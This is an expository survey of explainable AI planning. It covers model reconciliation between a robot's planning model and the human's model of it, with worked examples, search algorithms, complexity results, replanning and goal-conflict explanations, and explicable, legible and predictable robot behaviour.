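# Explainable AI planning and model reconciliation

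## Explainable planning and the gap between two models

Explainable AI planning is the study of how AI systems that choose sequences of actions can make their choices understandable to people. Planning software helps run space missions, delivery fleets and robots. It often produces plans that its users would not have thought of, which is a large part of its value but also why users keep asking for explanations. Tathagata Chakraborti, Sarath Sreedharan and Subbarao Kambhampati developed an influential approach called model reconciliation, which they began working on at Arizona State University. They argue that a plan puzzles people when their description of the task differs from the planner's, and that a good explanation corrects the differences that matter.

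A robot is scouting a building after a disaster, with a human commander outside. The commander's blueprint shows a short corridor leading straight to the room the robot must inspect, so when the robot goes the long way round, it looks like a waste of time. But the robot has detected rubble across the corridor, which makes the longer route the best one available. Neither has reasoned badly; they are working from different information. *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2021) uses a similar rescue mission as a running example. The robot and commander start with the same blueprint, but their maps diverge as the robot comes across collapsed walls and debris. In the illustrated case, the robot's best route runs through a passage that the commander's map shows as closed. Telling the commander that this passage is open is enough to explain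 the route, even though the two maps still differ elsewhere.

### What a planner works with

A planner needs a planning model, a formal description of the task. The model lists the facts that hold at the start ("the robot is in the lobby", "the corridor is clear"), the goal, and the available actions. Each action has preconditions (facts that must hold before the robot can take it), effects (facts it makes true or false), and a cost. For instance, driving down the corridor requires that the robot be in the lobby and that the corridor be clear; afterwards the robot is in the far room and no longer in the lobby. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan has a lower cost.

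Researchers usually write such models in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A PDDL model describes the robot's possible actions and their effects, and by convention gives no hints on how to search for a plan. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, cite planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice". They think this helps explanation, because a user can understand the model without knowing how the planner works.

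### Soliloquy, and the second model

Researchers had been explaining plans for decades before 2017. One well-known method explains an action by tracing its effects forward through the plan. For example, the robot fetched the key to open the door, and opened the door to reach the goal behind it. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) called most of the earlier work a "soliloquy" because it justified the plan in terms of the planner's own model and assumed that this would help the listener too. They granted that such an explanation may well help an expert "debugger" who knows how the system works internally, but it does little for the commander. "I took the stairs because they lead to the room" is true, but it doesn't tell the commander what was wrong with the corridor.

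*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, a survey by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), describes three audiences for explanations. People who design planning algorithms may want to see the search tree. People who write the planning models want to find faults in them. End users mostly want to know why this plan is a good one. They may not be able to tell because the reasoning is too long to do in their heads, or because they have a different model of the task, which better reasoning would not correct.

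The program therefore works with two models. The planner uses the agent model, M^R (R for robot), and the human model, M^H, is the one the person attributes to the agent. Suppose the long way costs 8 and the corridor costs 3. In M^R the corridor plan fails, which by convention gives it infinite cost, so the best plan costs 8. In M^H the best plan costs 3, so the robot's choice is not optimal. A plan calls for explanation when it is optimal in M^R but not in M^H. The models can also differ about the robot itself. In another standard example, a Fetch robot must tuck in its arm before driving, which looks like a pointless step to anyone who does not know that the robot might otherwise topple. In such cases the robot can sometimes behave as the person expects, which researchers call explicability. Otherwise it can explain its plan by correcting M^H until the plan is optimal there too.

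M^H is the robot's estimate of what the person has in mind, written in the planner's format, and it may be a poor one. As Sreedharan and colleagues put it, "there is, of course, no PDDL inside the human's head". Later papers write the human model as M^R_h, a reminder that it is somebody's picture of the robot's model. The 2017 paper assumed that the robot already had M^H, but acknowledged that in practice the robot would have to learn it. The robot can only explain what it takes to be true, so "correcting" the human model means bringing it into line with M^R, whether or not the robot is right about the world.

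### Contrastive, selective, social

The program's argument that a list of corrections counts as a good explanation draws on Tim Miller's survey of social science research on how people explain things to one another. Miller identifies three properties of these explanations.

Explanations are contrastive, because someone who asks "why A?" usually means "why A rather than B?", where B is an unstated alternative called the foil. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied, "That's where the money is." His reply explains why he robbed banks rather than something else, but not why he robbed rather than not stealing at all. Explanations are also selective, because people mention only a few of many causes, and social, because people tailor what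 they mention to what the listener already expects.

Model reconciliation has all three properties. It is social because it takes account of the human model, M^H. It is contrastive because the corrections make the plan optimal in that model, so the person can find no better alternative there and the explanation answers every foil at once. It is selective because it looks for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, to the best of their knowledge, no other method of explaining plans had all three properties.

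The claim about selection is the weakest of these. Several sets of corrections can tie for smallest, and the theory treats them as equivalent, but the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues reports that people value some of them more than others. Counting corrections therefore does not show which fact the commander would most like to hear. The social part is also limited, because in the basic version the robot takes account of the listener but gives the listener no chance to speak.

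### Replanning with the user's constraint

Fox, Long and Magazzeni, at King's College London, listed six questions that a planner should be able to answer. Three are about the choice of plan: why did you do that, why didn't you do what I would have done, and why is your way cheaper or safer than mine? The fourth is why something cannot be done. The last two come up during execution, when the user wants to know why the system needs a new plan now, or why it does not.

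To answer "why didn't you do what I would have done?", Fox and colleagues proposed running the plan up to the point of disagreement, inserting the user's action, and letting the planner continue from there. The user then sees how the suggestion would have affected the plan's cost. However, the planner may undo the suggestion and return to its old plan. Forbidding it to revisit the state before the user's action does not fully solve this, because it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later. In that case, the explanation is the difference in cost between the two plans from where they diverge to where they rejoin. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) describes an early implementation for the three questions about the choice of plan.

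Krarup and colleagues turned the idea into a general method, beginning with a study of what people ask about plans. Fifteen participants looked at plans in three scenarios and asked 168 questions, 157 of which were "why" questions. The researchers classed 89.9% of all the questions as contrastive and local, meaning that they compared a particular decision in the plan with an alternative. By far the most common type, with 75 questions, asked why the plan contained a certain action. This is decent evidence that people think in contrasts, but the hypothesis under test concerned users who know the model well, the situation where model reconciliation is least useful. Krarup and colleagues also cite a study of people assessing an agent in the game StarCraft, where over 70% of questions were "what" questions, apparently because the users were trying to uncover hidden information.

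Their method turns the user's question into a constraint, such as "do not use this action" or "do A before B". Software adds the constraint to the planning model, the same planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the new plan with the old one. The user can then add another constraint or go back and try a different one. The method doesn't require an estimate of the user's model, only a vocabulary that the user and planner share. The extra computing is usually modest. The median added planning time was below four seconds for every test problem, though the planner ran out of time on 86 of 840 restricted problems.

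More surprisingly, many of the constraints on the harder problems led to better plans than the original, even though a program had generated these constraints without looking for weak spots. Planners often cannot find the optimal plan for a large problem in the time they have, so a user who doubts the plan may be right. The 2017 definition of model reconciliation does not cover this case, because it assumes the plan is already optimal in M^R.

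Krarup and colleagues then tested the system with 20 volunteers. Those who saw the differences and costs highlighted gave a median satisfaction rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw only the old and new plans side by side. Both groups could replan, so the comparison suggests that the highlighting helped but does not show how much the replanning did. Several participants also wanted to know the logic behind the changes, which comparing two plans does not explain.

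### Showing which goals conflict

A single alternative plan can also mislead, since it may differ from the original in ways unrelated to the question. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* and proposed reporting what all the alternatives have in common. They consider tasks in which the planner cannot achieve every goal. In their example, two trucks have three packages to deliver, but one truck has 13 units of fuel and the other has none. If a user asks why the plan does not deliver package 0, the answer is that any plan that delivers it must give up at least one of the other two. With 16 units of fuel, that particular conflict disappears.

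The answer uses minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one goal makes the rest achievable. One way to find them is to start with all the goals and remove one at a time, running a planner on each set to test whether its goals can be achieved together. The search keeps each unachievable set whose smaller subsets are all achievable. In the worst case, the number of planner calls grows exponentially with the number of goals. On standard benchmarks, the resulting lists were often short enough to read, though in some domains they contained hundreds of conflicts.

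*RADAR-X* (2020) applies a similar idea to actions. The user proposes a foil, and the system searches for sets of actions in the foil that cannot occur together in any plan. The user then decides which action to drop, and the system suggests a revised plan.

### Correcting the user or exploring with them

These methods assume a different kind of user, one who has not yet settled on an objective. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020), in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, give the example of a mission control centre where scientists from different fields all have to be happy with the plan, but nobody yet knows the true objective. They argue that planning should "support the users in making up their minds". Their evidence for this is thin. They tested their web tool on six planning researchers from their own group and attached points to each goal to give them something to aim for. They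 admit that this contradicts the premise that users cannot put their preferences into numbers.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to translate between everyday questions and goal conflicts. For example, a parent who asks how to find time to cook dinner learns that it would mean dropping the children's match. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, and the system now suggests some.

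Researchers who work on model reconciliation reply that their framework can handle a foil. If the person asks "why not this other plan?", the robot corrects M^H until its own plan works there and costs less than the foil. An explanation that shows the robot's plan beats every alternative already covers this case. Krarup and colleagues say their method could be seen as a special case of model reconciliation in which the planner's model changes temporarily, instead of the person's.

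Each side can describe the other's method in its own terms, but the two methods suit different disagreements. If the commander asks for a plan through the short corridor, replanning finds no plan, and Krarup and colleagues left the explanation of unsolvable problems to future work. The commander needs to hear that there is rubble in the corridor. But suppose the commander wants the robot to stay off the stairs because rescuers are using them, and nobody has put that into the robot's model. Correcting M^H won't help, because the gap is in M^R. The robot can prove that its plan is optimal, and the commander still won't want it. Chakraborti and colleagues mentioned that a person might negotiate a change to the robot's model instead of accepting the explanation, but their definitions only cover changes to the human model.

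### From XAIP to HAXP

Both camps have shared a workshop at ICAPS, the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, since 2018. The first edition, ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), or XAIP, took place in Delft on 25 June. Four of its thirteen papers had at least one of the three reconciliation authors as a co-author. The organisers included Magazzeni and David Smith, whose 2012 talk on planning as an iterative process inspired much of the work on exploration. The invited speaker, David Aha of the US Naval Research Laboratory, discussed the explainable AI program of DARPA, the American defence research agency. He remarked that it "could have been called XML rather than XAI", since all eleven of its projects centred on machine learning.

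Vasileiou (2026) announced the workshop's ninth edition in March 2026 in *Call for Papers*, by which time it had been renamed Human-Aware and Explainable Planning. ICAPS's *HAXP* (2026) met in Dublin on 28 June, and only a small part of the day was about explaining a finished plan to a user. One keynote was about robots that must cooperate with partners they have never worked with before, and the other was about "even if" explanations, such as "even if you had asked for a $100 loan, we would have refused". Hoffmann, Eifler and colleagues presented further work on goal conflicts. Other papers covered dialogue planning, missions with several agents, robots that reason about what their human partners expect, and whether language models can explain plans well or detect what a user really wants. Only one paper, by Huanghua Sheng, Pascal Bercher and Sreedharan, mentioned model reconciliation in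 its title. They studied how hard it is to lie using model reconciliation.

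## How model reconciliation finds an explanation

To explain a plan that is optimal in the agent model M^R, the robot looks for corrections to the human model M^H, all of them true in M^R, that make the plan optimal there too. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) for the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The robot then needs a set of updates E such that

C(π, M^H + E) = C*(M^H + E),

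where M^H + E is the human model after the corrections.

In 2017, Chakraborti and colleagues used a looser definition, which counted any true corrections that narrowed the gap between the plan's cost and the best cost as an explanation. They called an explanation complete if it closed the gap. In 2021, Sreedharan and colleagues made completeness part of the definition. A complete explanation always exists, but finding a short one is difficult. Correcting every difference turns M^H into M^R, where the plan is optimal by assumption.

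An explanation may have to show both that the plan works and that no better plan is available. Suppose the commander of the rescue robot thinks a passage is blocked, and the robot's route goes through it. Once the commander hears that the passage is open, the route makes sense. But the commander may then think there is a shorter route, through the same passage and then along a corridor that only the robot knows is full of rubble. The robot has to mention the rubble as well.

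### Turning a model into a list

To count corrections, the robot first rewrites each model as a set of simple statements, one for each fact that holds at the start, each part of the goal, and each precondition, effect and cost of an action. Examples are "the corridor is clear at the start" and "moving requires a tucked arm".

Each update either adds to M^H one statement that only M^R contains or removes one that only M^H contains, so the robot can never tell the person something it believes to be false. Correcting a wrong action cost takes two updates, one to remove the old value and one to add the new one. If the models differ in n statements, there are 2^n possible sets of corrections.

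### The Fetch robot, case by case

The Fetch robot, which must tuck in its arm before driving, is small enough to check completely. It has to carry a block from one place to another, and its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck the arm, move, and put the block down. The person's model lacks three statements:

- (a) moving requires a tucked arm;
- (b) moving requires the robot to crouch, with its torso lowered;
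- (c) tucking the arm also makes the robot crouch.

Both models include a separate crouch action. In M^H the robot could pick up the block, move and put it down, so tucking looks like a wasted step. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss only some of the possible corrections. Working through all eight combinations from their example, with each step costing 1, gives this table:

| Corrections | Cheapest plan in the corrected human model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
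|---|---|---|
| none | 3 steps, no preparation | No, tucking is wasted |
| a | 4 steps, tuck first | Yes |
| b | 4 steps, crouch first | No, it fails because tucking does not crouch |
| c | 3 steps, no preparation | No, tucking is wasted |
| a, b | 5 steps, tuck and crouch first | No, it fails for want of a crouch |
| a, c | 4 steps, tuck first | Yes |
| b, c | 4 steps, tuck or crouch first | Yes, in a tie |
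| a, b, c | 4 steps, tuck first | Yes |

Only (a) works as a single correction, so {a} is the minimally complete explanation (MCE). But if the person later learns that (b) is also true, perhaps from the manual, they will think the robot has to tuck and then crouch, and the plan they had accepted will stop making sense.

The sets {a, c} and {b, c} avoid this problem because the plan stays optimal whichever of the three facts the person learns next. No single correction has this property, so both pairs are minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs). Chakraborti and colleagues give {b, c} as their example, which shows that an MME need not contain the MCE. But {a, c} is equally short and does contain it, so a robot could offer (a) first and add (c) if the conversation continued.

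The tie in the {b, c} row also matters because completeness rules out lower-cost plans but not equal-cost ones. A person who has heard (b) and (c) could still reasonably ask why the robot tucked its arm instead of just crouching.

### Four types of explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues compared the MCE and MME with two simpler types of explanation. A plan patch explanation lists every difference between the models that concerns an action in the plan, while a model patch explanation lists all the differences.

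| Type | Complete | Concise | Monotonic | Easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model patch | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MCE | Yes | Yes | No | Not always |
| MME | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |

The plan patch is incomplete because the mistake that matters may concern an action that isn't in the robot's plan. If the robot takes the long way round, a plan patch covers only the actions on that route and omits the rubble in the short corridor. Plan patches are also not always concise. In the 2017 tests, they often contained every difference between the models, including many that didn't affect whether the plan was optimal. For the Fetch robot, the plan patch and the model patch contain the same three differences.

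The choice between an MCE and an MME depends on how much it matters if later information contradicts the explanation. Sreedharan and colleagues compare completeness to school physics, where Newton's laws are enough for the problems at hand, although students learn Einstein's later. Monotonicity matters more to doctors, who tell patients less than they tell colleagues but don't want to contradict themselves at the next appointment.

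### Searching from both ends

The search for an MCE starts from M^H and works towards M^R. It keeps a queue of partly corrected human models. At each step it takes a model with the fewest corrections, runs an optimal planner on it, and compares the cost of the best plan with the cost of the robot's plan. If the two match, the corrections in that model are the explanation. Otherwise the search adds to the queue every model that is one more correction away. Because it tries smaller sets of corrections first, the first explanation it finds is as short as possible.

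Among models with the same number of corrections, the search saves time by first trying those whose corrections affect an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would currently expect. A correction that affects neither plan cannot change which of the two is closer to optimal.

The MME search starts from M^R and puts the person's mistakes back in. It looks for the largest set of mistakes that is harmless in any combination, and the MME corrects the rest. For the Fetch robot, leaving out either (a) or (b) is harmless, but leaving out both makes tucking look pointless. Leaving out only (c) breaks the plan. The search can therefore skip every model that lacks (c), including the one where {a} alone works. In four problems from Blocksworld, a standard test domain about stacking blocks, there were ten differences each, and this kind of skipping cut the number of models to examine from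 1,024 to between 32 and 128.

Both searches were slow in 2017, even on a 12-core machine. In one Blocksworld problem with ten differences, finding the MCE, which had two updates, took 18.9 seconds with the speed-up and 34.7 without it. Finding the MME, which had three updates, took 1,100.8 seconds. In another Blocksworld test, the time to find an MCE rose from 18.2 seconds with three differences to 109.4 with five, 600.1 with seven and 6,849.9 (nearly two hours) with ten.

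The MME search was faster than the MCE search in the Logistics problems, which are about deliveries. It took 8.6 to 13.7 seconds, while the MCE search took 71 seconds or more. Nearly all five differences between the models mattered there, so the MME search, which starts from the fully corrected model, soon ran out of mistakes it could put back. In eight of the twelve test problems, the MME was no longer than the MCE, so the person would have got the more robust explanation without having more to take in. In the other four, it had one to three more updates.

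Chakraborti and colleagues also tried replacing the optimality test with three quicker checks: that the plan works in the corrected model, that its cost has fallen or the person's expected plan has failed, and that every action in it contributes to a later action or the goal. This usually gave an explanation of the same size in about the same time. It saved the most time on two Logistics problems, but its explanations there were incomplete, with three updates instead of the five needed.

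### Why short explanations are hard to find

Some of this slowness is unavoidable. *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati, 2022) proves that deciding whether there is an explanation with exactly k updates is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for STRIPS models in which every action has cost 1, so that a plan's cost is its length. STRIPS models are a basic kind of planning model in which preconditions are lists of facts and effects add or delete facts.

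The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there an X such that, for every Y, some easily checked condition holds?" Here X is a set of corrections and Y is any possible shorter plan. The more familiar class NP has only the "is there an X" part, so a proposed answer is quick to check even if it is hard to find. A proposed explanation is not quick to check, because the robot must show that no shorter plan exists in the corrected model, and there can be exponentially many candidate plans.

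To show that the problem belongs to the class, Sreedharan and colleagues translated it into a logical formula:

∃X,Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ ¬φ₂(X,Y) ∧ φ₃(X,Z).

X encodes the corrections, Y encodes a possible shorter plan, and Z encodes the course of the robot's plan. The first condition fixes the number of corrections, the second requires that Y does not reach the goal, and the third requires that the robot's plan reaches it.

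"Complete" means the problem is also as hard as any other in the class. The proof turns an arbitrary formula of the form ∃X ∀Y φ into a planning task. Corrections to the starting facts choose the values of X, and any plan shorter than the robot's has to choose values of Y that make φ false. The robot's plan therefore has an explanation of the required size exactly when the formula is true, so a fast general method for finding explanations would solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ quickly. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how hard typical explanations are to find.

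### Faster searches

Some of the slowness was avoidable, because the 2017 search makes little use of failed sets of corrections. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, proposed a method that uses each failure to guide the next attempt. The method represents both models as logical statements and uses a solver to check whether a shorter plan is still possible after a candidate set of corrections. If it is, the method produces a list of further corrections, at least one of which must be in any explanation. The next candidate is the smallest set that contains at least one correction from every list so far, known as a minimum hitting set. The search ends when no shorter plan is possible.

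The 2017 search and the newer hitting-set method took similar times when the models had few differences, but the hitting-set method was up to a hundred times faster when they had more. When Vasileiou and colleagues removed several preconditions and effects from every action in the human model, the 2017 search solved none of the twelve problems within the 1,500-second limit. The hitting-set method solved all twelve, ten of them in under five seconds.

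However, the two methods solve slightly different problems. As Sreedharan and colleagues pointed out in the complexity paper, the hitting-set method mostly adds statements to the human model, and removes them only when they contradict the robot's model. Suppose a person wrongly believes that pressing a button also opens a door. If the robot's plan never uses the button, the belief may contradict nothing, but it can still make a shorter plan look possible. The robot then has to remove the belief, but the hitting-set method may leave it in place.

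In *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, Sreedharan and Bercher (2026) instead use existing planners for the whole task. A Stackelberg planning problem has a leader who acts first and a follower who responds. In their version, the leader makes up to k corrections and then carries out the robot's plan. The follower wins by showing that the plan fails or by finding a shorter one. If the follower cannot win, the leader's corrections are an explanation. This condition, that the leader has a move that defeats every reply, closely matches the form of the complexity result.

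The second version uses fully observable nondeterministic (FOND) planning, where actions can have several outcomes and the planner must succeed whatever happens. The outcomes represent every step a shorter plan could take, so the planner must choose corrections under which no shorter plan reaches the goal.

Sreedharan and Bercher tested both versions on 100 problems from four standard domains. They made each human model by randomly adding or deleting five starting facts, and gave every method 30 minutes per problem.

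| Method | Problems solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Stackelberg planning | 100 |
| Breadth-first search | 100 |
| Hitting sets | 70 |
| FOND planning | 18 |

Breadth-first search is essentially the 2017 method without the speed-up, and it did surprisingly well. On the largest problems in Zenotravel, a domain about air travel, it averaged about 50 seconds, while the Stackelberg version took over 300. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute the result to short explanations, which averaged between 1 and 3.6 corrections. A search that starts with the smallest sets finds such explanations early. In Blocksworld, where explanations were longest, the Stackelberg version was faster on every set of problems.

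The design of the test also helped breadth-first search. Five differences allow only 32 sets of corrections, and breadth-first search finds an explanation with two corrections within the first 16. The 2017 search became very slow at ten differences, which is more than the 2026 comparison tested. The 2026 comparison shows that simple search is good enough when the person is wrong about only a few things, but it doesn't show which method to use when there are many errors.

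### Does the plan have to be optimal?

Nearly all of this effort goes into proving that no better plan exists, which may not be necessary. A commander, for example, may be happy with a reasonably short route. In *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar (2025) calls the need for optimal plans "generally questionable". Hybrid systems combine separate actions with quantities that change continuously, such as a vehicle's speed. Optimal planning for hybrid systems in general is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can find the best plan in every case. Some restricted classes are easier. For timed automata, whose continuous quantities are all clocks, an algorithm can always decide whether a given state is reachable.

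The requirement is also hard to meet in ordinary planning, because a planner may run out of time before it finds an optimal plan. If the robot's plan is not optimal in M^R, even correcting every difference may not make it optimal in the person's model, so an explanation is no longer guaranteed to exist. The 2017 definition also assumes that the person can plan as well as the robot. Someone who can't may hear all the right corrections and still not see that the plan is optimal.

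Sreedharan and colleagues suggest accepting a plan whose cost is within a threshold δ of the best. This is a sensible model of a person who doesn't notice or care about small differences, but the robot must still rule out every plan whose cost is lower by δ or more, so the hard part of the computation remains. The threshold can also make the robot explain too little. The Fetch robot's plan has a cost only one step higher than the person expects, so with any δ above 1 the robot would explain nothing, and the person would accept the tucking without learning that the robot may topple without it.

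A better reply is for the robot to ask which alternative plan, or foil, the person has in mind. It then only has to compare that plan with its own in the corrected model, instead of showing that no other plan has a lower cost. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) reports that access to foils let its method handle much larger problems than the original approach. Explanations can also be shorter. If rubble blocks three short corridors that the commander's map shows as open, a complete explanation has to mention all three, but a commander who was thinking of only one needs to hear only about that one.

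But the person may then ask about the second corridor, and then the third. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the program, acknowledges that such explanations may take several rounds. Chakraborti and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the robot could instead guess the few plans the person is most likely to expect and address them together. They also noted that a robot explaining something it has already done can sometimes leave out part of an MCE. For example, a commander who has just watched the robot drive through a supposedly blocked corridor can work out that it was clear.

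Other researchers have dropped the optimality test. Sarwar uses model reconciliation to explain to a person who expects a plan why the task has none. The method compares possible paths in the two models and looks for a smallest set of constraints that no path can satisfy together. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) reconciles everything the robot and the person believe, including beliefs that don't affect the choice of plan. This avoids the optimality test, but it has the same weakness as the model patch, because the explanation gets longer as the robot and the person disagree about more things.

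## Acting as expected, showing intent, or explaining

A robot whose best plan would puzzle people doesn't have to explain it. It can choose another plan that still reaches the goal in M^R but is closer to what M^H predicts. This is explicable planning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, require that the plan π work in the agent model and that

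C(π, M^H) ≈ C*(M^H).

The plan must be close to optimal in the human model, so the person has nothing new to learn, but it may be suboptimal in the agent model.

Cost is only one way to measure how close a plan is to expectations. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) defines explicability by the distance between the robot's behaviour and the closest behaviour the person expects, and leaves the choice of distance measure open. The choice matters because two equally long routes through different wings of a building have the same cost but may have no actions in common.

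Sometimes the robot has no explicable plan. The Fetch robot, for example, cannot drive without tucking its arm, so every plan that works includes a step that looks pointless. The robot can act as expected only if the expected plan works in M^R, even if it is suboptimal, such as climbing over the rubble at some risk of damage. Otherwise, as Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explicability?*, the robot has to communicate.

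### Learning what people expect

Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, proposed choosing the plan that minimises

cost(π) + α · dist(π, π^H),

where π^H is the plan the person expects and α sets how much the distance matters. The difficulty is that the robot can't see π^H. Zhang and colleagues got round this by learning the distance from labels. They assumed that people understand a plan by assigning its actions to larger tasks, as when they interpret a series of arm movements as "picking up the cup". If a person can't assign an action to any task, the action is inexplicable. In their tests, a plan's explicability was the share of its actions that had a label.

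In one example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations. It picks up a resource beside the storage area but then drives in another direction. An observer can still label this move "observe", because one of the locations is that way. Then the rover turns round and drives back, and the observer has no label for that. A conditional random field, a statistical model for labelling sequences, learns from such examples to predict how people would label a new plan. The planner uses these predictions to guide its search.

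Zhang and colleagues first tested the method on simulated rover problems, with a program in place of the human labeller. They put the increase in plan length at about 10%, but the averages they list for six trials range from 0.4% to 12%, or 6.5% overall.

They then had a real robot build towers from light and heavy blocks that looked the same. Lifting a heavy block carried a higher penalty, so the robot's optimal plan was sometimes to leave a heavy block in place and stack light ones on top, even though this took more actions. Thirteen people watched videos of the optimal plan and the explicable plan for each of eight problems. They assigned 97.3% of the actions in the explicable plans to the task of building the tower, compared with 77.8% in the optimal plans. On average, they rated the explicable plans 9.65 out of 10 for comprehensibility and the optimal plans 6.92.

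This is a large difference, but the researchers chose problems where the optimal plan was likely to look odd. The test therefore shows that the method works when people would otherwise be confused, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

In 2018, Chakraborti and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on the labelling study, raised the deeper objection that a person may be able to say what an action is for without having expected it. The commander of a rescue robot might correctly label a detour "looking for survivors" and still be surprised by it. They also noted that people asked about their expectations may report their preferences instead, and that a model learned from a crowd may not suit the particular person watching the robot.

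### Showing which object the robot wants

Explicability assumes that the person knows the robot's goal. Someone clearing a table alongside a robot may not know which object it is reaching for, and needs to find out before their hands collide. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

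In the journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement. Each path ξ has a cost C[ξ], such as its length, and its predictability is exp(−C[ξ]), so shorter paths are more predictable. For legibility, the robot estimates how strongly the observer believes in each possible goal, using Bayes' rule. A goal becomes more probable if the movement so far would be an efficient way to begin reaching for it. The legibility score averages the observer's belief in the true goal G* over the whole movement:

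Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | ξ₀→ₜ) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt.

Here ξ₀→ₜ is the part of the path seen by time t, and f(t) is a weight that falls as time passes, such as the time remaining. A path therefore scores well if it reveals the goal early.

Suppose a robot's hand starts at the point (0, 0), with a red cup at (−3, 4) and a green cup at (3, 4). Each cup is 5 units away, and the robot is reaching for the green one. After moving one unit straight towards it, the hand is 4 units from the green cup and 4.82 from the red one. If the observer initially thought both cups equally likely and considers only the shortest way to complete each reach, they now assign a 69% probability to the green cup being the target.

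If the hand instead first moves one unit to the right, it is 4.47 units from the green cup and 5.66 from the red one, and the observer's belief that it is reaching for the green cup rises to 77%. But the whole path is now 5.47 units long instead of 5, which lowers its predictability score by about 38%. An observer who already knew that the robot wanted the green cup would wonder why it moved sideways first.

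Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas on novice users with three characters: a simulated point, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. They found that the two properties conflicted in practice as well as in theory. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) limited how far a path could stray from the expected one. Within that limit, optimising for legibility made the robot's goal significantly clearer to users, but more exaggerated movement confused them and made them less confident about its goal. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues) found signs that legibility also made joint work between people and robots more fluent.

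### Three terms that are easy to confuse

Dragan and her colleagues call a movement predictable if it matches expectations. In planning, that property is closer to explicability, and "predictability" means that an observer who has seen the start of a plan can tell how it will continue. Chakraborti and colleagues set out the planning terms in 2018 roughly as follows.

| Term | What the observer knows | What makes behaviour score well |
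|---|---|---|
| Explicability | The goal | It is close to a plan the observer expects |
| Predictability | The goal and the first steps | Few ways of finishing remain likely |
| Legibility | A set of possible goals | Few goals remain likely |

A plan can be explicable or predictable without being both. If two corridors of equal length lead to the room, either route is explicable because the commander would find it sensible, but the commander can't predict which one the robot will take. Once the robot has turned into a corridor with only one exit, its next move is predictable, but the commander may not know why it turned in there.

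Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that explicability will matter less as people get used to a robot's quirks. Legibility and predictability would still matter, because even a person with an accurate model of the robot needs to know what it intends to do.

### Explaining or complying

A robot can also combine explicable behaviour with explanation. Suppose a software update gives it many new manoeuvres. It could tell its user about a few of them and keep using its old, slower methods for everything else, so that the user isn't overwhelmed.

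To find such combinations, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati built a planner that chooses a plan π and a set of corrections E together. The plan must work in M^R and be optimal in M^H + E. Among the pairs that meet these conditions, the planner minimises

|E| + α · (C(π, M^R) − C*(M^R)).

The first term is the number of corrections, and the second is the extra cost of the plan multiplied by a weight α, which is the number of corrections worth making to save one unit of cost. A higher α favours explaining over doing what the person expects. A Mars rover with little bandwidth, for example, might use a low value.

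Suppose the robot's best route costs 8 and needs one correction, while the route the commander expects costs 10 and needs none. Explaining scores 1 and complying scores 2α, so the robot complies if α is below 1/2 and explains if it is above. More generally, if the better plan needs k corrections and saves d units of cost, the robot switches from complying to explaining at α = k/d. If the expected route is impossible in M^R, the robot has to explain or find some other plan, regardless of α.

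The planner can also find shorter explanations than the MCE search, which takes the plan as given. If two routes both have a plan cost of 8, but the first needs three corrections and the second needs one, the planner picks the second. It plans in successive corrected versions of the human model until it reaches one whose optimal plan is also optimal in M^R, then returns the best combination of plan and explanation found so far.

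The formula counts corrections without accounting for how hard they are to understand, as its designers acknowledge. It also covers only one task. If the robot in the example makes the same trip ten times, complying adds 20 units of plan cost, while the commander needs to hear the correction only once. Explaining is then better for any α above 1/20. A robot that weighs each trip separately with α = 0.4 would take the longer route every time, and the commander would never learn about the shorter one. Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2018 that most research on the subject covered only one-off interactions.

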